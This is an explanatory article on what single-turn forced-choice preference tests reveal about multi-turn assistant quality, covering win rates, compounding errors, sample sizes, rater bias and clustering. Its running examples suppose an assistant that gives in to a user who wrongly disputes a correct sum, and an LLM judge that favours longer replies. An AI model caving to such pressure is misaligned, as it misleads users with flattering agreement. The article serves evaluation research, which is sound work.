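# What single-turn forced-choice preference tests can and cannot show about multi-turn conversation

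## What the test measures and what it is asked to detect

A single-turn forced-choice preference test compares two AI assistants, or two versions of the same one, on single replies. A rater, who can be a person or a language model (called an LLM judge), reads one message with no earlier conversation and two replies to it, and must pick the better reply. After hundreds or thousands of choices, the developer counts how often each assistant won. The method is fast and cheap, and developers often use it to decide whether a change to an assistant had any effect.

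Suppose a developer retrains an assistant to follow more closely what the user said earlier in a conversation. The developer has the old and new versions each answer the same 400 messages once, then shows the pairs of answers to raters. The raters pick the new version 204 times, a win rate of 51%. If each pick were a fair coin flip, the new version would still be picked at least 204 times in about 36 out of 100 such tests.

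The retraining may have done nothing, but the 51% could also have other causes. The new version may be much more consistent with earlier turns, which the test could not show because it had no earlier turns. The messages may have been so easy that both versions answered them as well as anyone could, which statisticians call a ceiling effect. Or the new replies may be slightly better, but 400 judgments were too few to distinguish a slight difference from rater noise, the variation in choices that does not come from a difference between the systems. A developer can address the last two problems by using harder messages and collecting more judgments. Neither change would reveal greater consistency with earlier turns, because the test would still not include any.

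### The protocol

1. The developer samples messages, from logs of real use or from a published set such as AlpacaEval, a widely used collection of instructions for chat assistants.
2. Each system answers each message once, starting from an empty conversation. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so a pair is one draw from the many replies each system might have given.
3. A program shuffles which reply comes first. A rater's habit of favouring the left-hand reply then adds noise but favours neither system.
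4. The rater answers a fixed question and has no way to call a tie. The wording matters. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, tried thirteen questions on raters who were comparing whole dialogues. For the quality "interesting", agreement between raters ran from 69.6% to 86.7% depending on the phrasing. Each wording got only about twenty judgments, so the exact figures are soft.
5. The developer divides the new version's wins by the number of comparisons. The result is the win rate.
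6. The developer tests the win rate against one half. If raters have no preference, the number of wins in n comparisons follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2, like heads in n coin tosses. For 204 wins in 400 the two-sided p-value is about 0.73, far above the customary threshold of 0.05.

The last step assumes that the judgments are independent, which is false if a handful of raters supply most of them. Li and colleagues limited each crowdworker to a few pairs because results had replicated better that way in their preliminary trials.

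The observed win rate is an estimate of the true win rate p, the share of choices the new version would get if the developer could draw unlimited messages, replies and raters from the same sources. The preference margin δ is the distance of p from one half, δ = |p − 1/2|, so the developer's best guess at δ is 0.01. The number of judgments needed to distinguish a margin of that size from zero depends on the desired statistical power, the probability that a test gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists.

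Because p is an average over messages and raters, preferences that point in opposite directions cancel, so a win rate near one half can occur even when preferences are quite strong. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, gives an example from a paper he wrote with Terry thirty years earlier. Two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, judging each pair of diets five times. With the tasters pooled, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 comparisons, and the test for a difference gave a chi-square of 1.07 on two degrees of freedom, which is far from significant. But one taster had chosen the first diet in one of ten comparisons, and the other had chosen it in seven of ten. The chi-square for disagreement between them was 8.50, also on two degrees of freedom.

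### A family of designs

If a developer alters what the rater sees, or how the rater answers, the result is a different test, sometimes under the same name.

In a fixed-context test, both systems answer the last message of the same prewritten conversation. Dialogue researchers in the 2010s also called this "single-turn", so readers of older papers have to check which kind of test the term refers to. According to Li and colleagues, those researchers took the history from logs of people talking to each other and varied one utterance. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which an LLM judge compares a model's reply at the end of a conversation of up to eight user turns with a reply to the final instruction alone. It fills the assistant's side of the history with another model's replies so that every system tested gets the same context.

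A rater can also choose at every turn of a live conversation. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had crowdworkers chat with what looked like one partner. After each message, the worker saw two candidate replies, one from each system, and the chosen one became the actual reply. By the fourth turn, the history usually contains replies from both systems, so neither is continuing a conversation made up only of its own replies. One of the questions was "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?", which workers had to answer from just one more reply by each system.

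Raters see the most when they compare two whole conversations side by side, a method Li and colleagues proposed in 2019. The rater reads both conversations, ignores the other speaker in each, and picks the better system. This is an own-history test because each system replies to a history that contains its own earlier replies.

Many designs allow ties. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors put questions to two anonymous models and vote, with "tie" and "both are bad" among the options. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collects votes on voice assistants during people's ordinary conversations and counts a tie as half a win. Other designs drop the comparison and ask for separate scores. Smith and colleagues also had workers mark each reply of a single system as they chatted and rate the system from 1 to 5 at the end, but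 found that such scores depended heavily on the day they were collected.

| What the rater sees | Forced choice | Choice with ties | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply to one message | Single-turn forced-choice preference test | Most votes on Chatbot Arena | A mark for each reply |
| One reply after a fixed context | Graf and colleagues | Close relative: Gosai and colleagues | A mark for the last reply |
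| Every reply in a live conversation | Smith and colleagues, turn by turn | The same with a tie button | Smith and colleagues, marks during the chat |
| Whole conversations | Li and colleagues | Chatbot Arena, if the visitor chats on before voting | Smith and colleagues, rating at the end |

### Process-level quality and faithfulness across turns

The developer with the 51% wanted to detect something that belongs in the bottom row. Suppose a user planning four days in Lisbon says that her father uses a wheelchair and asks for a hotel. The assistant suggests one in the Baixa, the flat quarter near the river, at €140 a night, and promises to keep the whole plan free of steps. She asks about restaurants and gets a sensible list. She asks what to do on Saturday morning, and the assistant proposes a walk up through the lanes of the Alfama to the castle and suggests arriving before the crowds.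 Finally, she asks for the total cost and gets a clear breakdown that lists the hotel at €110 a night.

A rater who saw only one of these replies and the message just before it would find little wrong with it. The Alfama is a good suggestion for a Saturday morning in Lisbon. But the plan breaks the assistant's promise by sending a wheelchair user up a hill full of stairs, and the budget is €30 a night short.

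The failure is a lack of faithfulness across turns, which means keeping to the facts, instructions and commitments established earlier in the conversation. Faithfulness across turns is a process-level quality, a property of a whole conversation that no single reply has by itself. Another is avoiding repetition, which Li and colleagues used as their example when arguing against single-turn comparisons.

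Recent benchmarks define consistency in slightly different ways. *ToolTurns* (2026) counts an assistant as consistent if it reuses facts from its tools without changing them, does not contradict itself, and keeps its references to values and results stable. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates agreement with the original instructions ("prompt-to-line") from agreement with the speaker's own earlier lines ("line-to-line"). The Lisbon assistant fails the line-to-line test because it contradicts its earlier hotel price. Neither kind of agreement is the same as accuracy. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), on simulated patients for mental-health interviews, points out that an unsupported clinical claim can stay consistent from one turn to the next. Similarly, if the Lisbon assistant had quoted €110 from the start, it would have been consistent but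 still wrong about the hotel.

A score for a whole conversation may still be calculated from ratings of single replies. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how assistants use stored memories of a user, reports a "strict failure" whenever at least one reply in a conversation fails. This captures the risk over a whole conversation, but the judge rates each reply independently, so the count may miss a contradiction between two replies that each pass. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025), a paper on voice agents, warns that single-turn tests alone cannot capture inconsistency or the build-up of errors, but it grades one randomly chosen turn from each simulated conversation.

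Some failures seen in long conversations can also appear in a single reply. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) list seven failures characteristic of multi-turn assistants. They rightly argue that two of these, contradicting an earlier turn and dropping an instruction after several turns, cannot appear in a single-turn setting. The other five (evasion, disorganised answers, fabricated answers, needless refusals and failure to ask for clarification) can all occur in reply to an opening message, where a rater has some chance of catching them. A developer therefore needs to know which failure the retraining was supposed to fix before choosing a test.

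### From handwriting samples to LLM judges

The method is about a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, showed how to place things on a scale for qualities that can't be measured physically, such as the excellence of handwriting, by comparing them two at a time without allowing ties. He started from the fact that one observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. The proportion of wins then gives the distance between two items in units of that fluctuation. In his simplest case the distance is √2 times the normal deviate of the win rate, so a 51% win rate puts two items about 0.035 units apart. Bradley and Terry's 1952 model, which grew out of taste testing, gives each item i a positive worth πᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). According to Bradley, Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess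 in 1929, and Thurstone's model and Bradley and Terry's give very similar results in practice. With only two items, Bradley and Terry's analysis reduces to the coin-toss test in step 6 above.

Dialogue researchers adopted the method in the 2010s, and by 2019 Li and colleagues counted single-turn pairwise evaluation among the two most used human tests in their field. Preference was becoming the goal as well as the measure. In *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020), Roller, Boureau and colleagues aimed for an agent that people would on average prefer to a human partner in open conversation. From 2022, developers trained large language models on people's choices between replies. Chatbot Arena began collecting votes in April 2023 and had about 240,000 by January 2024, with an average of 1.3 turns per vote. Since every vote has at least one turn, roughly 70% or more of them must have rested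 on a single exchange. Also in 2023, the benchmarks AlpacaEval and MT-Bench used GPT-4 instead of human raters.

### Where developers use single-turn comparisons now

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the most visible user of this kind of test. After voting, visitors can now continue the conversation with a newly drawn pair of models, both of which receive the winning reply as context. But LMArena (2025) found that around 70% of votes were the first in their session. By 21 August 2026, the text leaderboard was based on more than 7.9 million votes on 394 models, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026).

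The top models score close together. For the last full week of November 2026, ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 ± 10 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520 ± 5. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 7-point lead is a win rate of 51%, the same figure that disappointed the developer.

Companies also use the site as the imagined developer did. Arena's *FAQ* explains that they enter unreleased models under code names and regularly test many variations to find the best one. LLM judges now do much of this work. Tang and colleagues report that these judges score training data, screen models before release and rank checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model in training. The Allen Institute for AI used AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1 as the judge for its open model Olmo 3. Graf and colleagues observe that open training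 data is also still mostly single-turn. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found that most instruction-following benchmarks stop after one or a few turns, and built one that checks whether an assistant still obeys a user's constraint late in a long conversation.

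## Why one reply may carry no information about a conversation

A system's opening replies may contain no information about how it behaves later, once its own replies are part of the conversation.

### Two assistants with identical first replies

Let u₁ be the user's first message, r₁ the assistant's reply, u₂ the user's next message, and so on. The assistant writes reply rₜ based on the history Cₜ = (u₁, r₁, u₂, …, rₜ₋₁, uₜ). A system is a rule that takes any such history and assigns a probability to each possible reply.

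The history C₁ contains only the user's first message, u₁. Every later history also contains the system's own replies and the messages the user wrote after reading them, so two systems that start from the same message will usually have different histories by turn 3. Let dₜ(π) be the distribution of histories that a system π receives at turn t after writing all the earlier replies itself (notation adapted from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*). This distribution is the same for every system at turn 1 and depends on π from turn 2 on.

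A single-turn test draws histories only from d₁. A process-level quality is an average over whole conversations, Q(π) = E[q(u₁, r₁, …, u_T, r_T)], where q scores a conversation of T turns in which π wrote every reply. How a system replies to one-message histories does not constrain how it replies to longer ones, so two systems can behave identically on d₁ and have very different values of Q.

Suppose assistants A and B have the same probability of giving any particular reply to any first message. From the second turn on, B stays consistent with what the user has said, while A ignores everything except the latest message. On the Lisbon trip, A recommends the steps of the Alfama to the wheelchair user and B does not. In a single-turn test, the rater sees a message and two replies drawn independently from the same distribution, in shuffled order. For every pair in which the rater's choice favours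 B, there is an equally likely pair with the replies swapped between the assistants, in which the same choice favours A. The true win rate is therefore exactly one half, and the preference margin δ is zero.

That holds for any rater, even a panel of experts with unlimited time. Extra judgments only bring the observed win rate closer to 50%. At the 0.05 threshold, the test will give a significant result in at most 5% of runs, whether the developer collects 400 judgments or four million, and half of those false positives will favour A.

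Developers do build pairs like this. For example, a memory component that summarises the conversation so far has nothing to summarise at turn one. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested an even simpler pair, using three models and 48 maths problems whose details arrived one message at a time. Each model answered every turn both with its own earlier replies in the context and with the user's messages alone. At the first turn both contexts consist of u₁, so a single-turn test would compare a model with itself. At the last turn GPT-4o-mini solved 33 of the 48 problems with its earlier replies and 43 without them. Mistral-7B solved 3 with them and 17 without. Both differences were significant after correction for testing three models, but a smaller one for Llama-4 Scout (41 with, 46 without) was not. The two contexts also differ in length, so Şenol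 does not attribute the whole effect to what the replies contained.

### When the first reply carries a little information

Most retraining changes first replies at least slightly, and a small difference per reply can become a large one over a conversation. Suppose that assistant A wrongly gives in to the user in 3% of its replies and assistant B in 1%, for example by accepting that a correct sum is wrong because the user insists. If each reply contains such a lapse with probability h, independently of the others, then all T replies in a conversation are free of lapses with probability (1 − h)ᵀ, and at least one lapse occurs with probability 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. For 20 replies, that is 1 − 0.97²⁰ = 45.6% for A and 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2% for B, a gap of 27 percentage points, compared with two points for a single reply.

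An ideal rater comparing single replies from A and B would always prefer the firm reply when exactly one of them gives in, and otherwise pick at random. Only A gives in in 0.03 × 0.99 = 2.97% of pairs, and only B in 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.97%. B's win rate is 50% plus half the difference, or 51%, the same result the developer got from 400 judgments. Detecting a margin that small with 80% power takes about 20,000 judgments. If the same rater compared whole 20-reply conversations and preferred the one that stayed firm throughout whenever only one did, B would win 63.7% of the time. Real raters may do worse. If they liked being agreed with and always chose the reply that gave in, B's single-turn win rate would be 49%.

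The calculation also assumes that assistants can give in on the first turn. A user who says "no, you're wrong" is usually objecting to an earlier reply. If users can't push back before turn two, neither assistant gives in in its first reply, and the win rate goes back to exactly one half.

Independence is a convenient assumption and probably a false one. After an assistant has agreed that a correct sum is wrong, its agreement stays in the history and may make the next lapse more likely. Let the rate be h until the first lapse and g for every reply after it. The share of conversations with at least one lapse does not change, because g has no effect until a lapse has already happened. The average number of lapses does change, to

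1 − (1 − h)ᵀ + g × [T − (1 − (1 − h)ᵀ)/h],

where the square bracket is the average number of replies that come after a first lapse. With independent lapses, A averages 0.6 per conversation and B averages 0.2. If g is 50% for both, the averages rise to about 2.9 and 1.1.

If the 3% is instead an average over all the replies in A's conversations, dependence bunches the same number of lapses into fewer conversations, and 45.6% is too high. In the extreme case, where the replies in a conversation are either all lapses or all free of them, only 3% of conversations contain a lapse. A developer who measures the lapse rate from logged conversations therefore needs to check for bunching before using that rate in the formula.

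Two assistants can also have the same lapse rate on the first reply and differ only in g. If both start at 3%, but one stays at 3% after a lapse and the other rises to 50%, the first averages 0.6 lapses per conversation and the second averages 2.9. A single-turn test cannot tell them apart because their first replies are equally good.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found this kind of dependence in long tasks. Models made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier errors, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it, though letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models that went wrong during a conversation did not recover.

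### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Robotics researchers had already worked out how bad such dependence can get. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert, such as a person steering a car in a racing game. The programmer records the situations the expert met and the action taken in each, trains the program to predict those actions, and measures its error rate ε on the same kind of situations. But once the program is steering, its own actions determine which situations it meets next. If it takes a bend slightly too wide, it ends up on the verge, where the expert never drove, so the recordings contain no example of what to do there.

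Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if the loss at each of T steps is between 0 and 1, the program's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. This is because the program has T chances to make a first mistake, each with an average probability of at most ε, and a mistake can spoil at most all T steps. For ε = 3% and T = 20, the limit is 12 spoiled steps out of 20. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected number would be 0.6.

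The worst case is not what usually happens, but some problems come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Trained and tested on correct previous items, it has error rate ε. Left to run on its own output, it makes an expected

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

mistakes. The same formula describes a process in which one mistake makes every later item wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With 3% and 20 steps it gives 4.4 mistakes, more than seven times the 0.6 that the test on correct items would suggest.

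Being able to recover from mistakes keeps the total loss down. Ross and colleagues showed that if the programmer measures ε on situations the program itself got into, and a single wrong action adds at most u to the loss when the expert takes over immediately, the total extra loss is at most uTε. If an expert could quickly correct the mistake, u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T. Their training method, DAgger, lets the program act, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and trains the program on the answers.

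Theorists have since argued about how often quadratic growth occurs. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no learning method can avoid it without further assumptions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that growth can be linear with a different training objective if the expert is deterministic and the program uses the same rule at every step. In its tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, performance relative to the expert did not get worse as the task got longer. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found a strong dependence on length in tasks where the program sees only part of the situation. It suggested that this happens more because the program cannot represent what the expert does than because it has too little data.

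That debate is mostly about how much data a learner needs. Foster and colleagues still accept that the T²ε limit can't be improved in general when only the error rate on the expert's situations is known. Similarly, in chat, a system's error rate on histories that somebody else wrote does not determine its error rate on its own. The numbers don't carry over to chat, because a conversation has no single correct reply at each turn and a user can do some of the expert's work. If the woman planning the Lisbon trip notices that the hotel figure has dropped from €140 to €110, she can say so and the budget gets corrected. If she doesn't, the mistake goes into everything that depends on the total.

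The comparison also overstates what single-turn tests measure. Researchers in imitation learning measure ε at every step of the expert's run, whereas a single-turn test covers only the first step. A fixed-context test is a closer match.

### Fixed context and own history

A fixed-context test starts from a prewritten conversation, so raters can judge replies at later turns and tell that B remembers the wheelchair and A does not. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for voice assistants, uses this design and gives a good reason for it. If each assistant instead replied to a series of recorded user messages, one unexpected early answer could make the next recording nonsensical. With a fixed history, every system gets the same input, so the comparison is fair and repeatable.

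But the systems did not write the scripted history. *One Battle After Another* (2025) objects that a scripted conversation leaves out how a model's earlier replies shape what follows. An assistant that tends to make rash promises never has to deal with them later, because the script supplies its earlier replies. An own-history test, in which each system continues from its own replies, includes these mistakes. However, the two conversations then diverge, which adds noise, and a person or program has to play a user who reacts to what the assistant wrote.

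*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a model inherits another's conversation. A simulated user talked to each model and adapted to its replies, and a checker decided whether the final reply met the requirements built up along the way. In scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, the failing model was then given the successful model's entire conversation up to the last message, and it passed in 62.5% of cases. When passing models were given the failing models' conversations, they failed in 60.4% of cases. When a model got a conversation from its own earlier run, no verdict changed. The two percentages overstate how often verdicts would flip in general, because they cover only scenarios on which two models had disagreed. Flips in opposite directions can also cancel in an average, as the two tasters' preferences did. Over 200 matched cases,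 the overall pass rate was 32.5% with a fixed history and 36.5% in live conversation.

In *Hy-MultiTurn*, a benchmark of long Chinese conversations, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) varied whose replies were used for the assistant's side of the conversation. The scores below give the weighted percentage of requirements that the final reply met, averaged over 17 model configurations.

| What the final reply requires | Model's own earlier replies | Replies by GPT-5.5 | No assistant replies |
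|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact the user mentioned in passing | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Using the latest of several revised values | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Holding back until formal conditions are met | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

On revised values, a fixed-context test would overstate these models' scores by 14 points. Deleting the assistant's replies raised scores just as much, which suggests that the models were picking up outdated values from their own earlier summaries. On facts mentioned in passing, GPT-5.5's replies helped because they often restated the fact as an explicit requirement. The experiment used one run and one LLM judge, so small differences in the table mean little, but some differences between models are large. On recall, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.6 with its own history and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 13.8. With GPT-5.5's history, they scored 66.3 and 54.3. Giving both models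 the same good replies reduced the gap from 65 points to 12.

A developer cannot correct for this by subtracting a constant. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write the early turns and another write the last. On a test of instruction following, the switch changed success rates by between −8 and +13 percentage points. Some models did worse after almost any other model's replies, and others did better.

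### The case for using first replies as a proxy

A developer could accept all of this and still defend the single-turn test. The two assistants with identical first replies are logically possible, but training seldom produces a system that is careful at turn one and careless at turn two. An assistant that is too eager to please may praise a bad poem in its first reply and also abandon a correct answer in its sixth. If one stable disposition causes both, the first reply is evidence about the sixth and takes much less work to collect. The example of independent lapses is the ideal case, because with the same h at every turn, the lapse rate in first replies determines the rate for whole conversations.

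Some evidence supports this view. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that 36.4% of user turns in real multi-turn conversations were self-contained, so a reply to one of them is much like a reply to an opening message. Quality also held up well when one-sentence summaries replaced all the earlier assistant replies. Graf and colleagues' results for ten models imply a correlation of about 0.99 between win rates on single messages and win rates on the same requests at the end of a fixed conversation.

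The argument holds only if the disposition can show in a first reply, which rules out a tendency to contradict earlier turns. Raters must also notice the disposition and prefer the better behaviour. Finally, its effect on the two scores must be strong compared with everything else that affects them. If the single-turn score and the whole-conversation score each correlate 0.7 with the disposition and have nothing else in common, they correlate only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other.

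Dispositions do not always carry over from one setting to another. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between 72 possible donation recipients. The choices predicted the models' donation advice in separate queries almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, but had no detectable effect on how well the models performed complex tasks for those recipients. Models that do well on one type of multi-turn task also do not always do well on another. Across 22 model configurations, Ye and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.90 between their six types of multi-turn task.

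The proxy's most serious weakness is that it may work for comparing different models but fail for judging a change to one model. The ten models behind the correlation of 0.99 range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.2, and such large differences in general ability will show up on almost any test. Graf and colleagues also had a judge compare each model's reply at the end of a conversation with its own reply to the same request alone, which isolates what the model loses in conversation. Across the ten models, that measure has a correlation of only about 0.26 with the single-turn win rate. When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned an early version of Olmo 3 on 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations, its single-turn win rate barely changed, from 23.9% to 25.1%, while its win rate at the end of fixed conversations rose from 10.0% to 24.1%.

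A developer can check whether single-turn scores predict multi-turn performance by scoring many systems twice, once with single-turn comparisons against a common opponent and once on whole conversations built from each system's own replies, and correlating the scores. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports a check of this kind, with separate single-turn and multi-turn tracks. The two rankings correlated fairly well (0.73), but GLM-4-32B rose from sixth on single turns to first on multi-turn conversations, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

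The number of systems matters as much as the number of judgments. With ten systems, an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9, and with fifty the range is still about 0.5 to 0.8. Rater noise in either score pulls the correlation towards zero, so the developer should score each system twice on separate samples to measure how repeatable the scores are. A developer who wants to know whether a retraining worked should use before-and-after pairs from earlier retrainings, ideally including some aimed at the same fault, and correlate the change in the single-turn score with the change in the whole-conversation score.

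## How many judgments are needed to tell an effect from chance

If a difference appears in first replies, a developer can detect it by collecting enough judgments. The number needed depends mostly on the preference margin δ, and for small margins it is far larger than most developers would guess.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose the true win rate is p = 1/2 + δ and the developer collects n independent judgments. The observed win rate varies from one run to the next, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is near one half, this is close to 1/(2√n). For 400 judgments, that is 2.5 percentage points.

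A two-sided test at the 5% level gives a significant result when the observed win rate is more than 1.96 standard deviations from one half. For this to happen in 80% of runs, the true win rate has to lie 0.84 standard deviations beyond that threshold. The margin must therefore be δ = (1.96 + 0.84)/(2√n), and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²/(4δ²) ≈ 1.96/δ².

The second 1.96 is 2.80² divided by 4, and it matches the first only by coincidence. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, giving n ≈ 2.63/δ².

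| True win rate | δ | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power | Chance that 400 judgments give a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 19,600 | 26,300 | 6% |
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,900 | 6,570 | 11% |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,050 | 48% |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 | 98% |
| 65% | 0.15 | 87 | 117 | over 99% |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. The formula is a good approximation. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests whether language models favour their own answers to medical questions, calculated that it needed about 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power, close to the 117 in the table.

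The developer who got 204 wins in 400 comparisons had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true win rate was about 57% or more. If retraining had raised the true win rate to 52%, the test would have missed the effect about nine times in ten.

### Sizing the 3% and 1% example

If assistant A wrongly gives in to the user in 3% of its replies and assistant B does so in 1%, perfect raters give B a 51% win rate, and the developer needs 19,600 forced choices to tell this from chance. If raters are imperfect, the developer needs more. For example, when exactly one reply contains a lapse, they might pick the reply without it 90% of the time, and guess when both replies or neither contain one. B then wins 0.9 × 2.97% + 0.1 × 0.97% + 0.5 × 96.06% = 50.8% of comparisons. B's margin above 50% falls from 1 percentage point to 0.8, and the number of forced choices needed rises to about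 30,700.

The developer could instead collect whole conversations of 20 replies and count how many contain a lapse. With independent lapses, the shares are 45.6% for A and 18.2% for B. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for comparing two average scores. If every conversation with a given assistant has the same chance of a lapse, it reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/(p_A − p_B)²

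conversations per assistant. That is 7.85 × (0.248 + 0.149)/0.274², or about 42.

| Method | Sample for 80% power | Replies to read |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between single replies, raters right nine times in ten | 30,700 pairs | 61,400 |
| Forced choice between single replies, perfect raters | 19,600 pairs | 39,200 |
| Forced choice between whole conversations, perfect raters | 105 pairs | 4,200 |
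| Counting conversations with a lapse, every lapse spotted | 42 per assistant | 1,680 |
| Counting single replies with a lapse, every lapse spotted | 766 per assistant | 1,532 |

In a forced-choice test with perfect raters, showing whole conversations instead of single replies cuts the reading needed by about nine tenths. But if raters count lapses instead, single replies take slightly less reading than conversations. The forced choice therefore accounts for much of the reading that the single-turn test requires. In 96% of pairs neither reply contains a lapse, so the rater has to guess, which adds noise but no information. A developer who knows which fault to look for can often save a lot of money by having raters count it instead of choosing between replies.

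Like the other single-turn methods in the table, counting lapses in single replies works only if they occur in first replies.

The figure of 42 comes from a normal approximation that is unreliable for so few conversations, and the usual correction raises it to about 49. It also assumes that the checker never misses a lapse and that lapses are independent. If lapses were so clustered that only 3% of one assistant's conversations and 1% of the other's contained any, the developer would need 766 conversations per assistant, or about 30,600 replies in total. The table also leaves out the user's messages, which the checker has to read too, and the cost of producing the conversations.

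### How rater error shrinks the margin

The increase from 19,600 to 30,700 follows a general rule. Suppose a perfect rater would choose B in a share p of pairs, and a real rater agrees with the perfect one with probability a on every pair. B's observed win rate is then ap + (1 − a)(1 − p). Its margin over one half is (2a − 1)δ, where δ = p − 1/2 is the perfect rater's margin. Rater error therefore multiplies the margin by 2a − 1 and the required sample by 1/(2a − 1)².

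If a rater agrees with a perfect rater with probability a, the developer needs 1.56 times as many judgments at a = 0.9 as with a perfect rater, 2.8 times as many at a = 0.8, and 6.25 times as many at a = 0.7. When a perfect rater would choose B 55% of the time, a rater with a = 0.7 chooses it only 52% of the time, so the developer needs 4,900 judgments instead of 785. At a = 0.5 the rater chooses at random, and no number of judgments can reveal the difference.

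Developers rarely know a, because they have no perfect rater to compare with, but they can estimate it from how often two raters agree. If the raters err independently, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so the growth factor equals 1/(2 × agreement − 1). Li and colleagues found 69.6% and 86.7% agreement with different wordings of one question, which give factors of about 2.6 and 1.4. Raters who share a bias agree more often than independent raters would, so this method can underestimate the growth factor.

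A judge's errors may also favour one side. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) models an LLM judge that marks answers as correct or incorrect, using its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). The share of answers the judge marks correct is FPR + (TPR − FPR) × the share that are actually correct. In a preference test, TPR is the chance that the judge picks B when B's reply is better, and FPR is the chance that it picks B when A's is better. If both kinds of error are equally likely, TPR − FPR equals 2a − 1. But suppose the judge favours long replies and B writes longer ones, so that TPR is 0.8 and FPR is 0.4. If each assistant gives the better reply half the time, the judge will still pick B 60% of the time. Collecting more judgments would not correct this bias, and would make the developer more confident that B is better.

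One remedy is to have people judge some of the pairs and use their choices to correct the LLM judge's bias on the rest. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that this becomes worthwhile when the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores reaches about 0.4. At that level, the effective human sample is about 1.5 times its actual size, so 400 human judgments with the correction give about the same precision as 600 human judgments alone.

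### Clustering by rater and by prompt

The formula also assumes the judgments are independent. If 20 people judge 20 pairs each, and some of them simply like B's style, the developer has fewer than 400 separate pieces of evidence.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between judgments in the same cluster. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For the 20 raters, a correlation of only 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. This reduces the effective sample size from 400 to about 205 and raises the smallest win rate the test can detect with 80% power from 57% to 60%.

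Judgments also cluster by prompt. If four people judge the same pair of replies to each of 100 messages and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1.9. When both kinds of clustering occur, their extra terms add, which makes the design effect about 2.85, and the 400 judgments give about as much information as 140 independent ones.

The developer can calculate clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, directly from the data without guessing ρ. For a preference test, the developer scores each win as 1 and each loss as 0, then subtracts the overall win rate from each score. The developer multiplies these deviations together for each pair of judgments in the same cluster. If judgments in a cluster tend to go the same way, the products are mostly positive, and adding them to the ordinary variance makes the standard error larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage,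 Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one, which would take about nine times as many questions to offset. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to more than two models and lists multi-turn conversations as one kind of cluster that the analysis should account for. In the paper's simulations, clustering made standard errors 1.4 to 2.1 times larger. So a developer who scores all 20 replies in each of 42 conversations should not treat them as 840 independent replies.

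### More prompts or more raters

With N prompts and K judgments on each, the variance of the win rate is approximately

(1/4) × [ρ/N + (1 − ρ)/(NK)].

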